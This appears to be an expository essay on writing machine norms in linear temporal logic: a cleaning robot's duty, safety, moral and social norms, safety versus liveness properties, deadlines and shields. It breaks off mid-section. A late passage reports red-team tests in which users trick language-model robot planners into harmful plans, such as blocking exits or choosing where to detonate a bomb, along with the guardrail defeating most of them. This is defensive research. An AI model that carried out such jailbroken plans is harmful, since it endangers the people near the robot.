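# Duties, safety norms, moral norms and social norms for machines in linear temporal logic

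## Linear temporal logic and the four norms of a cleaning robot

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing what happens over time. It adds a few operators, such as "always" and "until", to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Each formula is true or false of one whole course of events. Pnueli (1977) proposed LTL as a way to reason about computer programs and held that the prevailing notions of a correct program all reduce to invariance, where something holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one thing leads in time to another.

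A formula that describes how a program should run can also describe how a robot should behave among people over time, and it then starts to look like a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, wrote four norms in LTL for a simulated vacuum cleaner and labelled them a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm. Their own interest was in what a machine should do when its norms conflict, and the four norms served mainly as an illustration. The labels alone do not settle what difference remains between a duty and a moral norm once both are formulas, but the example is small enough to examine in detail.

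### The robot's world

The robot has to clean the floors of one or more rooms. A simulated human wanders between the rooms at random and occasionally makes a mess in the room they are in. The robot's battery and "health" both run down. It can recharge the battery at a dock in one of the rooms, but it cannot regain lost health. Every mess has a dirtiness, the number of time steps it takes to vacuum up. Some messes damage the robot when it vacuums them, and some injure a human who walks into the room.

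Time runs in discrete steps, and the robot takes one action at each. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirtiness from a mess and uses two units of battery. Waiting uses one unit of battery, except at the dock, where it adds three. A docked robot can only wait or undock. Otherwise it can move north, south, east or west, and when it is in the same room as the human it can warn them about a mess, after which they can walk into it unharmed. Once the robot's battery or health runs out, its only action is one that Kasenberg and Scheutz call *beDead*, which does nothing. The simulation therefore never halts, which suits LTL because its formulas are about infinite sequences.

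### Traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a simple statement that is true or false at each step, such as *roomsClean* or *robotDamaged*. A trace is the infinite sequence of states a system passes through, where each state lists the atomic propositions true in it. The trace leaves out everything else about the world, such as the battery level or the direction the robot moved, unless a proposition represents it.

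Suppose the human is on the phone and makes a mess of two units. The robot vacuums for two steps, the human hangs up, the robot goes to its dock, and nothing changes after that. With four propositions, the trace looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and all later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roomsClean | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| talking | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
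| docked | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| robotDamaged | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Five operators are enough for everything that follows. If p and q are any two formulas, then:

- X p ("next") is true at a step if p is true at the step after it.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q") is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one.
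- p W q ("weak until") is true if p U q is true, or if p simply holds forever.

On the trace above they come out as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and all later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X roomsClean | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F talking | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| G roomsClean | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| talking U docked | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
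| roomsClean U talking | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| roomsClean W talking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. This trace fails G roomsClean because the rooms are dirty at two steps, even though they are clean at every later step. It also fails talking U docked, because the phone call ends at step 3 and the robot docks only at step 4. If the call had lasted one more step, the formula would have been true from the start. The last two rows differ from step 3 onwards, where the rooms stay clean but nobody talks again, so weak until is true and until is false. At steps 1 and 2, both formulas are true although the rooms are dirty, because both kinds of until are true whenever the right-hand side holds, whether or not the left-hand side does.

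In the standard semantics, G and F both include the present time step, as in Katoen's (2019) lecture slides, *Model Checking Lecture #7*. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the operators in terms of "future" time steps, which might seem to exclude the present, but a short companion paper, *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018), explicitly describes G as covering "all present and future time steps".

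Each operator also satisfies a law that relates its truth now to its truth at the next step, and a machine can use these laws to track a formula as it runs. G p is true now exactly when p is true now and G p is true at the next step. Until, p U q, is true now exactly when either q is true now or both p is true now and p U q is true at the next step. Weak until, p W q, satisfies the same law with W in place of U. Katoen distinguishes the two by size, since the traces of p U q form the smallest set that satisfies the law and those of p W q form the largest. The two sets differ only in the traces on which p is always true and q never is.

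### Safety properties and liveness properties

That remainder points to a more general division between requirements that can fail at an identifiable moment and those that can only be put off. Leslie Lamport first described the two classes in the 1970s, calling them "safety" and "liveness". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its standard definition. The paper treats a property as the set P of all infinite sequences of states that have the property.

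- P is a *safety property* if every sequence σ outside P has some finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning α has at least one infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

G ¬robotDamaged is a safety property because if the robot is ever damaged, there is a first step at which this happens, and no later step can undo the violation. F docked is a liveness property because however long the robot has stayed away from its dock, there is always a possible continuation in which it gets there. Lamport (2019) makes the same point in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* with the formula "eventually x = 3". One would need the entire infinite sequence to know that this formula is false.

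The definition counts every continuation that one can write down, even one that could never happen. F docked is a liveness property even if the robot's battery dies halfway across the room and it will never dock again, because liveness depends only on the formula.

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example. The formula p U q is the conjunction of the safety property p W q, which says that p does not stop holding before q holds, and the liveness property F q, which says that q eventually holds. They also prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the proof, the safety property is C, the smallest one that contains P. The union of P and everything outside C is a liveness property, and the only sequences it shares with C are those in P.

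The word "safety" has two meanings here. The term "safety property" describes a property's logical form. The "bad thing" it rules out can be anything, such as a dusty floor or an explosion, as long as one can identify the step at which it happened. Kasenberg and Scheutz use "safety norm" to describe the content of one of their norms, which protects the robot from damage.

### The four norms

The norms in words, in LTL and with their authors' labels are these:

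| Norm | In words | In LTL | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | "Ensure that all rooms are clean" | G roomsClean | duty |
| N2 | "Do not be damaged" | G ¬robotDamaged | safety norm |
| N3 | "Do not injure humans (or allow them to be injured)" | for all x: G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | moral norm |
| N4 | "Don't talk to humans while they are speaking" | for all h: G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) | social norm |

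LTL has no "for all". In a world with finitely many individuals, "for all" abbreviates a conjunction with one copy of the formula for each individual. The condition human(x) restricts the norm to people. In N4, r stands for the robot, and the formula means that at every step, for every human h, the robot keeps silent until h is not talking. If h is not talking now, the until condition is true at once and the robot is free to speak.

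The table gives N3 with a pair of brackets that the paper omits. There the formula reads ∀x. G human(x) → ¬injured(x), whereas N4, on the next line, has its brackets in place. Whether they matter depends on how far G reaches. By the usual rule, which Katoen gives in his slides, an operator with one argument, such as ¬ or G, binds more tightly than an operator with two, such as → or U. On that rule G applies to human(x) and stops there, so that N3 as printed means:

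(G human(x)) → ¬injured(x)

The literal formula means that if x is human at every step, then x is not injured. No temporal operator applies to "not injured", so that part concerns only step 0. If a human is unhurt at step 0 and cuts a foot on broken glass at step 4, the literal formula is true of that trace but the bracketed one is false. A robot with the literal formula as its moral norm would have fully met the norm before its first action.

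This is surely a slip of notation. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, the robot accepts damage to itself in order to clear away broken glass that might injure the human later, and a norm that applied only to step 0 would give it no reason to do so. The usual precedence rule is also only a convention. In *LTL operator precedence rules*, Finkbeiner (2022) told his students that the order of operators in his lecture notes did not match the popular textbooks, and that correcting it changed how the formulas in one of their exercises should read. If G applied to everything up to the end of the line, N3 would be correct as written. Kasenberg and Scheutz state no convention, though, so a reader or a program that parses formulas has to adopt one.

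A later paper from the same laboratory, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), removes the difficulty. It describes a system that answers questions about its norms in English. To make this possible, each norm must follow a fixed pattern of quantifiers, then a single G or F applied to one conjunction, which may be negated. N3 fits the pattern as "for all x: G ¬(human(x) ∧ injured(x))", which is equivalent to the bracketed version and makes clear what G covers. N4 does not fit because the pattern does not allow the until operator.

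With N3 read as intended, N1, N2 and N3 all have the form "always p", where p is a condition that can be checked at a single step (N3 has one such condition for each individual). All three, including the duty and the moral norm, are therefore safety properties in the sense of Alpern and Schneider. Only N4 has a different form. If the propositions in the first three formulas were renamed a, b and c, a reader could not tell which formula was the duty and which protected people from injury. The labels depend on what the propositions stand for, why people care about them, and perhaps how much weight each norm carries against the others. The formulas contain none of this information, and the algorithm that plans the robot's behaviour does not take the labels as input.

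None of the four formulas contains a symbol for "ought". Kasenberg and Scheutz treat each formula as obligatory, meaning that the robot ought to act so that the formula is true of the trace. If the formula is false of the trace, the robot has violated that norm.

### Planning in a Markov decision process

The robot controls only its own actions and the human moves about at random, so the robot cannot simply pick a trace that satisfies its norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choice under uncertainty. An MDP consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state; a set of actions available in each state; and, for each state s and available action a, a probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in each state s′ at the next step. For any s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. A state of the cleaning world must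 include everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the robot and the human are, how much battery and health remain, and which messes are where. In their tests, the human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so if the robot waits, the states in which the human has changed rooms have a total probability of 0.125.

An MDP usually also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition and which the agent tries to maximise. Kasenberg and Scheutz replace it with a labelling function, which gives the atomic propositions true in each state. The labels connect the model to the logic by turning a path through the MDP, which is a sequence of states, into a trace.

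A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the robot's policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens, so each formula has a certain probability of coming out true. The aim is to find a policy that makes this probability as high as possible. Such a policy may have to depend on the past as well as the present state. For example, a robot might start in the middle of three rooms in a row, with the formula "eventually in the west room, and eventually in the east room". When it returns to the middle room, the right direction depends on where it has already been.

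Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by translating the formula into an automaton, a method they take from earlier work on motion planning. The automaton is a small machine that reads the trace step by step and stores only the information needed to evaluate the formula. N2 needs just two memory states, "no damage so far" and "damage". The automaton starts in the first and moves permanently to the second at the first step where robotDamaged is true. More complicated formulas need more states and a rule about which states the automaton may visit only finitely often and which it must visit infinitely often. An automaton with such a rule is a deterministic Rabin automaton. The planner then forms a larger MDP, called the product, whose states are pairs of a world state and an automaton state, so the current state includes the relevant past.

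The planner searches the product for regions where the robot can stay forever, can get from any state to any other, and can satisfy the automaton's rule by repeatedly visiting every state. Once inside such a region, the robot can ensure that the formula is satisfied. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching one of these regions, which a linear program computes.

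One can plan for several norms at once by joining them with "and" into a single formula. This works as long as some policy has a chance of keeping them all. Otherwise, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, and the method cannot rank a robot that cleans all day above one that never leaves its dock. Kasenberg and Scheutz address this by letting the robot suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty that depends on the norm's weight. The robot needs this option even if N1 is its only norm, because the human keeps making messes and a single mess makes G roomsClean false.

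## Duties: what a machine must keep doing

Kasenberg and Scheutz call N1 a duty but don't define the word. Their example fits an ordinary meaning of duty as a task that someone must do because of their role. The robot in the simulation is responsible for keeping the floors clean, just as a night guard is responsible for patrolling.

An agent can drop one of its own goals when the goal is no longer worth the trouble, but it cannot release itself from a duty. A guard who is tired of patrolling still has a duty to patrol until the employer releases them. An LTL formula does not show this difference. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, write the goals of software agents as LTL formulas, and G roomsClean could be a goal as well as a duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's design makes the distinction through the order of planning, where norms first restrict the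 robot's actions and a separate algorithm for goals or rewards can then choose among the actions that remain.

The line between a duty and a prohibition is less sharp. An agent can usually comply with a prohibition by doing nothing, whereas a duty usually takes work. But Hashmi (2015), in *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks*, follows the common view in legal theory that to forbid something is to require its opposite. On that view, G roomsClean is also a prohibition on dirty rooms. How much work the robot must do to comply depends on its surroundings. In an empty flat with clean floors, it could comply by sitting in its dock forever, but not if a human is making messes.

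### Why the floors cannot always be clean

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's first test, N1 is the robot's only norm. The robot starts in one of two rooms with a full battery of 10 units, and the human starts in the other. At each step the human makes a mess with probability 0.2, and each mess takes two steps to vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz call N1 "impossible to fully satisfy" because the human makes messes and because the robot must either stop to recharge or run out of power and never vacuum again.

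The human's messes alone give the robot zero probability of satisfying G roomsClean, however fast it reacts. The probability that the human makes no mess for n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11% for 10 steps, about 1 in 70,000 for 50 steps, and zero over an infinite trace. The battery adds to the difficulty because cleaning two messes uses 8 of its 10 units, and the human makes two messes every ten steps on average, so the robot often has to stop and recharge.

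The formula is consistent because it is true of any trace on which the rooms are always clean. The model allows such a trace, since nothing forces the human to make a mess, but the trace has probability zero. N1 therefore conflicts with the world rather than with another norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as two obligatory things that are not possible together, and N1 fits this definition only if the same obligation counts as both.

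### Ought implies can

The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, says that nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do. N1 seems to violate it. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention the principle as one that logicians weaken to stop a single conflict from making everything obligatory, but they do not discuss whether N1 violates it.

That depends partly on what "can" means. If it is enough that some possible trace satisfies the norm, N1 passes, because the human might never make a mess. But that would have little to do with the robot's abilities. A stricter test requires the robot to have a strategy that guarantees the norm is satisfied whatever the human does, and N1 fails it. Broersen's *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* treats "ought implies can" in a logic built to describe such strategies.

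If we conclude from the strict test that N1 is not an obligation, then the robot has no duty to clean and does nothing wrong by staying in its dock all day. This seems too lenient, since the robot could have kept the floors clean much of the time.

One solution is to split the duty into steps, so that the robot has a separate duty to have the rooms clean at each step. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues do this in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (2025) for duties that require a condition to hold over a period. Their logic renews a one-step obligation at every step until a deadline, so the duty remains in force after the first violation. "Ought implies can" would then excuse the robot only at steps where it could not have kept the rooms clean, such as the step at which a mess appears. The LTL formula does not make this distinction, since a single mess makes it false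 for good. Kasenberg and Scheutz make the distinction outside the formula, by penalizing the robot for each step at which it suspends the norm.

Another solution is to reject N1 as the wrong formula. An employer who tells a cleaner to keep the floors clean expects them to deal with the mess when someone drops a cup, and doesn't treat the mess itself as neglect. LTL can express this expectation in several ways.

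### Clean again and again

The weakest candidate is GF clean, where "clean" is short for roomsClean. It means that at every step, the rooms are clean now or will be later, so they are clean infinitely often. Formulas of this form express recurrence.

In the simulation, the robot can satisfy GF clean with probability 1. An MDP has finitely many states, so the amount of mess is bounded. Some number of steps N is therefore always enough for the robot to recharge and clean everything, as long as it never lets its battery run out and the human makes no new mess in the meantime. The probability that the human makes no mess for N steps is 0.8ᴺ. This may be tiny, but it is constant, so an infinite trace will contain infinitely many such periods with probability 1. The human could still keep the rooms dirty by making a mess at every step forever, but that has probability zero.

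Another candidate is G(¬clean → F clean), which means that whenever the rooms are dirty, they are clean at some later step. It looks more like an instruction because it has a trigger and a response, but it is equivalent to GF clean. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose GF clean is true. Then F clean is true at every step, so the implication ¬clean → F clean is also true at every step.
- Suppose G(¬clean → F clean) is true, and take any step. If the rooms are dirty, the implication gives F clean. If they are clean, F clean is true because F includes the present. Either way F clean is true at that step, and since the step was arbitrary, GF clean is true.

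The trigger adds nothing here because it is the negation of the required result. A different trigger can change what the formula requires. For example, G(reported → F clean) requires clean rooms only after someone reports a mess, so it is true of a trace on which the floors stay dirty forever and nobody reports it.

GF clean has a serious weakness as a duty because it is a liveness property: any finite beginning, however filthy, could be followed by clean floors forever. No finite delay in cleaning violates it, so an owner who comes home to a year's dirt cannot show that the robot has broken its norm. A planner that only maximises the probability of satisfying GF clean may also choose a policy that cleans once every million steps, since that policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The only mistake such a robot cannot repair is letting its battery run out while the rooms are dirty.

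Kant distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, requires something definite, so one can tell when a person has broken it. An imperfect duty, such as helping others, leaves a person some freedom about when and how much to help. Like an imperfect duty, GF clean leaves the timing open, but it is much looser. Someone who has never helped anybody has already failed in the duty to help, whereas the robot can put off cleaning forever and at no moment will it have failed. A cleaner can usually choose when to mop, but only within limits, and the formula needs a deadline to express those limits.

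### Clean within k steps

The formula F≤k clean means that the rooms are clean now or at one of the next k steps. It abbreviates clean ∨ X clean ∨ XX clean and so on, up to k copies of X, so it needs no new operator. The formula G(¬clean → F≤k clean), a pattern called bounded response, requires that whenever the rooms are dirty, they become clean within k steps. It allows at most k dirty steps in a row, and with k = 0 it is equivalent to G clean.

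Suppose a mess appears at step 3 and is gone at step 5:

| Step | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and all later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | yes | no | no | yes |
| ¬clean → F≤1 clean | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ¬clean → F≤2 clean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F clean | yes | yes | yes | yes |

G clean fails at step 3, when the rooms are dirty. The bounded response with k = 1 also fails there, because the rooms are still dirty at step 4. With k = 2 it holds, because the rooms are clean again at step 5, two steps later. GF clean also holds, and would still hold if the rooms had stayed dirty until step 5,000.

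The right value of k depends on what the robot can do. For a mess of two units, the tightest deadline the robot could meet is k = 2, and it could do so only if it is already in the room with enough charge. If it is docked in the other room, it needs one step to undock, one to move and two to vacuum, so k must be at least 4.

A bounded response is a safety property, because k + 1 dirty steps in a row are a violation that no later cleaning can undo. The automaton that tracks it needs one memory state for each number of consecutive dirty steps from 0 to k and one more for failure, or k + 2 in all.

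Even with a fixed deadline, the duty is impossible to keep in this simulation. The human makes a mess at each of k + 1 consecutive steps with probability 0.2ᵏ⁺¹, which is about 1 in 3,000 for k = 4. Because this probability is positive, such a run of messes will eventually happen with probability 1, and the rooms will then be dirty for k + 1 steps whatever the robot does. A longer deadline makes violations rarer, but the probability of never violating the norm is still zero.

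Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, argue that "always" is also too strong for agents that have to maintain some condition while outside events disturb it. One of their examples is a robot that has to keep the space in front of it free of obstacles while an adversary keeps adding new ones. Another is a program that should have no commands waiting in its queue. If commands arrive in a constant stream, the queue may never be empty, but the program may still be working correctly.

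They propose a weaker requirement, *k-maintainability*. The agent must have a rule for choosing actions that brings it back to a desired state within k steps from any state it might get into, provided that no outside event interferes during those steps. If something does interfere, the agent starts again from wherever it ends up. For the cleaning robot, one can write a similar condition in LTL with a proposition newMess, true at the steps where a new mess appears. With k = 2, the formula is:

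G(¬clean → (X(clean ∨ newMess) ∨ XX(clean ∨ newMess)))

Whenever the rooms are dirty, at one of the next two steps either they are clean or there is another new mess. If k is large enough for the robot to recharge and clear the largest possible backlog, the robot can keep this norm whatever the human does, and any violation can still be detected after finitely many steps.

The exception has a drawback, because every new mess also excuses an idle robot. With k = 4, a given stretch of four steps has no new mess with probability 0.41, so an idle robot would soon violate the duty. With k = 20, the probability of twenty steps without a new mess is only about 1%, so the robot could neglect its work for a long time before violating the duty.

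Nakamura and colleagues also point out that designers can sometimes limit the interference. If a system is k-maintainable and each step takes at most t seconds, allowing one outside event every k × t seconds gives the system time to recover. A database can hold back new updates until it has dealt with the last one, but the cleaning robot has no such control over the human.

### Obligations with deadlines in law

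People who check whether companies comply with regulations face similar questions about timing. Hashmi classifies legal obligations by when they are in force and what counts as violating them, with examples from Australian law:

- A *punctual* obligation is in force at a single moment, and its content must be true at that moment. A telephone company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone.
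- An *achievement* obligation is in force over an interval, and its content must be true at least once in that interval. If the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days to acknowledge it.
- A *maintenance* obligation is also in force over an interval, but its content must be true throughout. While a complaint is unresolved, the company must not take credit action over the disputed amount.

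Hashmi also separates obligations that persist after a violation, which he calls *perdurant*, from those that lapse. For example, a company that must acknowledge an email within two days still has to acknowledge it after missing the deadline.

In these terms, N1 is a maintenance obligation that never ends. An employer would normally expect a cleaner to meet something closer to a series of achievement obligations, one for each mess.

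Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, considers using G for maintenance obligations and F for achievement obligations, replacing G with until if the obligation is in force only for an interval. Here G and F express the timing of an obligation and do not mean "ought". Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, warn that translating "obligatory" as "always true" does not work.

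The until operator also requires the deadline to arrive, so Soldà and colleagues reject it for obligations whose deadline may never arrive. In LTL, weak until avoids this particular problem. In the patterns below, t is the trigger, p is what the agent owes, d is an event that serves as a deadline, and k and m are numbers of steps, with m > k.

| Kind of obligation | LTL pattern | Machine example |
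|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(t → p) | Whenever the robot reverses, it sounds a warning tone at the same step |
| Achievement, with a time limit | G(t → F≤k p) | After a spill, the floor is dry within k steps |
| Achievement, before an event | G(t → (¬d W p)) | After someone reports a mess, the robot clears it by the time the guests arrive |
| Maintenance | G(t → (p W d)) | After someone opens the robot's casing, the motor stays off until they close it |
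| Persists after a missed deadline | G(t → F≤k p) and, as a separate norm, G(t → F≤m p) | The robot should deliver a parcel within k steps, and if it is late, it still has until step m |
| Lapses after a missed deadline | G(t → F≤k p) alone | The robot should call its owner to a live broadcast within k steps of the start, after which there is no point |

An obligation that persists after a missed deadline needs two separate norms, one requiring p within k steps and the other requiring p within m steps, where m is greater than k. Suppose p means that a robot's parcel has arrived. Meeting the first deadline also meets the second, so joining the norms with "and" would add nothing to the first. If the robot missed the early deadline, the combined formula would be false whether or not the parcel ever arrived. With separate norms, a late robot has violated the first but can still satisfy the second.

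An agent can meet some achievement obligations, which Hashmi calls *preemptive*, before the trigger occurs. In one of Hashmi's examples, a lender has 14 days after making a credit contract to give the borrower a copy, but need not do so if the borrower already has one. The pattern G(t → F≤k p) doesn't capture this, because it requires p to hold at or after the trigger. If a robot has to warn someone about broken glass, and an earlier warning should count, a designer can replace p with a proposition *warned* that stays true after the first warning.

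*Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) combines several of these kinds of duty in a simulated sea guard of drones, helicopters and boats. At least one drone or helicopter must monitor a restricted area at every moment. When an unauthorised boat enters the area, one of the guards must intercept it within three steps. If none does, the duty to intercept expires, and someone must send a report to headquarters within another three steps. The paper describes the norms with deadlines as liveness properties because they require an action, but they are safety properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because three steps without an interception are enough to establish a violation.

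The same paper shows how easy it is to confuse achievement with maintenance. Gasparini and colleagues wanted exactly one guard to intercept each boat, and wrote this as an obligation with a deadline. A model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a system for a violation, found a run in which a drone began to intercept the boat and a helicopter joined it later. The norm counted as fulfilled as soon as the drone began, because at that moment exactly one guard was intercepting. They needed a second norm that prohibited more than one guard from intercepting the same boat.

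Deadlines also make such checks slower, because the model needs a timer for every obligation in force. With three guards, two unauthorised boats and deadlines of three steps, the model checker explored 870,165 states and took 25 hours. With deadlines of one step, it explored 75,245 states and took 16 minutes.

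## Safety norms: what must never happen to the machine

N2, the formula G ¬robotDamaged, differs from a typical duty in that the robot can usually comply by leaving things alone. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, the robot starts with 10 units of health, which it can lose but never regain.

### Whom N2 protects

People avoid injury mainly for their own sake, which philosophers call a prudential reason. A vacuum cleaner probably has no interests of its own, so N2 more plausibly protects the owner, who would have to pay for a replacement, than serves as a prudential norm for the robot. In that case, the owner could waive N2. If they would rather have a clean floor than an unscratched robot, the robot does nothing wrong by getting scratched.

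N1 already gives the robot some protection, because a robot without health cannot vacuum. But in the simulation, a robot with 2 units of health cleans as well as one with 10, so a planner with only N1 would let the robot take some damage whenever this made the floors cleaner. N2 covers damage that the owner cares about but that doesn't affect cleaning.

An owner cannot waive a rule that protects somebody else. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave a robot three safety rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The first two protect people around the robot. The third protects both the robot and people, since in one test they asked the robot to enter an unsafe area "to harm itself or nearby humans". Kasenberg and Scheutz separate these cases by labelling the norm against injuring humans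 a moral norm, and they give it 200 times the weight of N2.

### Safety as content and as form

Whether a norm is about safety and whether its formula is a safety property are independent questions, as these four examples show:

| | Safety property | Liveness property |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | G roomsClean | GF roomsClean |
| Safety norm | G ¬robotDamaged | GF docked |

GF docked requires the robot to return to its charger again and again. It is a safety norm in content because it keeps the robot from running out of power, but in form it is a liveness property, like GF clean. Alpern and Schneider note that the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every sequence has. That property forbids nothing, so no useful norm can be both.

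In a particular world, however, a safety property and a liveness property can permit the same behaviour. Let *dead* be true once the robot's battery or health has run out, and suppose that every step away from the dock uses at least one unit of battery. A robot that satisfies G ¬dead must dock at least once every ten steps, so it also satisfies GF docked. A dead robot never docks again, so a robot that satisfies GF docked is never dead. The two formulas therefore agree on every trace the simulation can produce. One is still a safety property and the other a liveness property because those definitions also cover traces the simulation cannot produce, such as one where a dead robot comes back to life and docks.

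Some authors use the terms more loosely. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni's *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the "safety fragment" of LTL as the formulas without until. This fragment includes F docked, which is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. The strict definition matters for enforcement because a filter on the robot's actions can prevent a violation only if the violation happens at a particular step.

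### When damage becomes unavoidable

To satisfy G ¬p, a planner has to avoid p and also every state from which it can no longer prevent p. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

As an example of computing the states to avoid, suppose a robot works near a staircase with a wet floor at the top, and let p mean that the robot has fallen.

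| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| dock | wait | dock |
| dock | leave | hall |
| hall | back | dock |
| hall | forward | landing |
| landing | back | hall |
| landing | forward | wet floor |
| wet floor | back | landing, or edge if the wheels slip |
| wet floor | forward | edge |
| edge | back or forward | fallen |
| fallen | wait | fallen |

The computation works backwards from the fall and builds up a set U:

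1. Put every state where p is true into U. Here, U starts as {fallen}.
2. Add each state in which every available action has at least one possible next state in U.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The first round adds *edge*, because both actions there lead to a fall. The second adds *wet floor*, because going forward leads to the edge and going back might. The third adds nothing, because a robot on the landing can go back to the hall without risk. The result is U = {fallen, edge, wet floor}. From each of the other three states, the robot has an action certain to keep it outside U, so it can ensure that it never falls. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many states and each round except the last adds at least one.

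*Wet floor* is in U even if the wheels almost never slip, because the computation always assumes the worst outcome for the robot. Computer scientists call this a safety game, with the world as the robot's opponent, and they call the states outside U the *winning region*.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks every action that could take the robot out of the winning region. In the staircase example, it blocks only going forward from the landing. The robot can take any other action, and the designer does not need to know how it chooses its actions.

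Alshiekh and colleagues designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise have to take a harmful action to learn that it is harmful. One version of the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the agent choose and replaces its action only if it is unsafe. They prove that both versions enforce the norm and that neither blocks more actions than necessary, given what the designer knows about the environment.

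The same method works for safety properties that depend on the past, because the game can include the states of the formula's automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. For closing, the formula is:

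G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

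The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the hall floor is also wet and the model leaves this out, the shield may act too late. Designers can include more possibilities in the model, but this makes the shield more restrictive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield that prevents a simulated car from colliding with another car at an intersection when information about the other car's movements arrives late. The shield allows for the most dangerous moves the other car could have made during the delay. As the delay grows, the shield intervenes earlier and for longer, even if the other driver does nothing dangerous.

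A strict safety norm can also leave the agent with a winning region that is safe but useless. Neufeld and colleagues tested norms on a merchant in a computer game who earns rewards by carrying goods through a forest to a market. Bandits attack in some parts of the forest. Under the norm G ¬at_danger, the merchant can never leave the home area, because every journey reaches a point where the only way forward is through a dangerous area.

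### Safety rules for robots and software agents

RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, enforces LTL rules on robots whose plans come from a language model. Users can trick such a model into planning something harmful. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model, which is not given the user's request, to turn the three general rules into LTL formulas about the robot's current surroundings. For example, if the map shows a person in some part of the building, a formula may forbid the robot from driving there. An automaton checks the proposed plan against the formulas, and RoboGuard replaces any plan that fails.

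The tests included requests to block an emergency exit, collide with a person and find the most harmful place to detonate a bomb. Without RoboGuard, the best method of tricking the planner produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of simulated attempts. With RoboGuard, that rate fell to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its harmless tasks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks.

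Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the system enforces whatever formulas it receives, so they trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong formulas. Some tests, for example, required the second model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When they stopped this model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, attacks in an office building succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%.

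*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to customer service agents that look up orders and issue refunds. One rule requires an agent to identify a customer before opening their order, which one can write in LTL as ¬openOrder W identified. Before each action, a solver checks whether it would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. If it would, the agent has to choose another action.

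On a standard set of retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without this check, and GPT-5 83.7%. With the check, both followed them 100% of the time. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Rules of this kind are easier to enforce than a norm against collisions. A software agent can always decline to open an order, so it never reaches a state where it cannot avoid breaking the rule. The solver can therefore check an action just before the agent takes it, whereas a shield for a moving car has to look ahead.

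### Safety norms under chance

A worst-case shield fails if every action carries some risk, however small. Every state then enters U in the first round, so the shield cannot allow any action.

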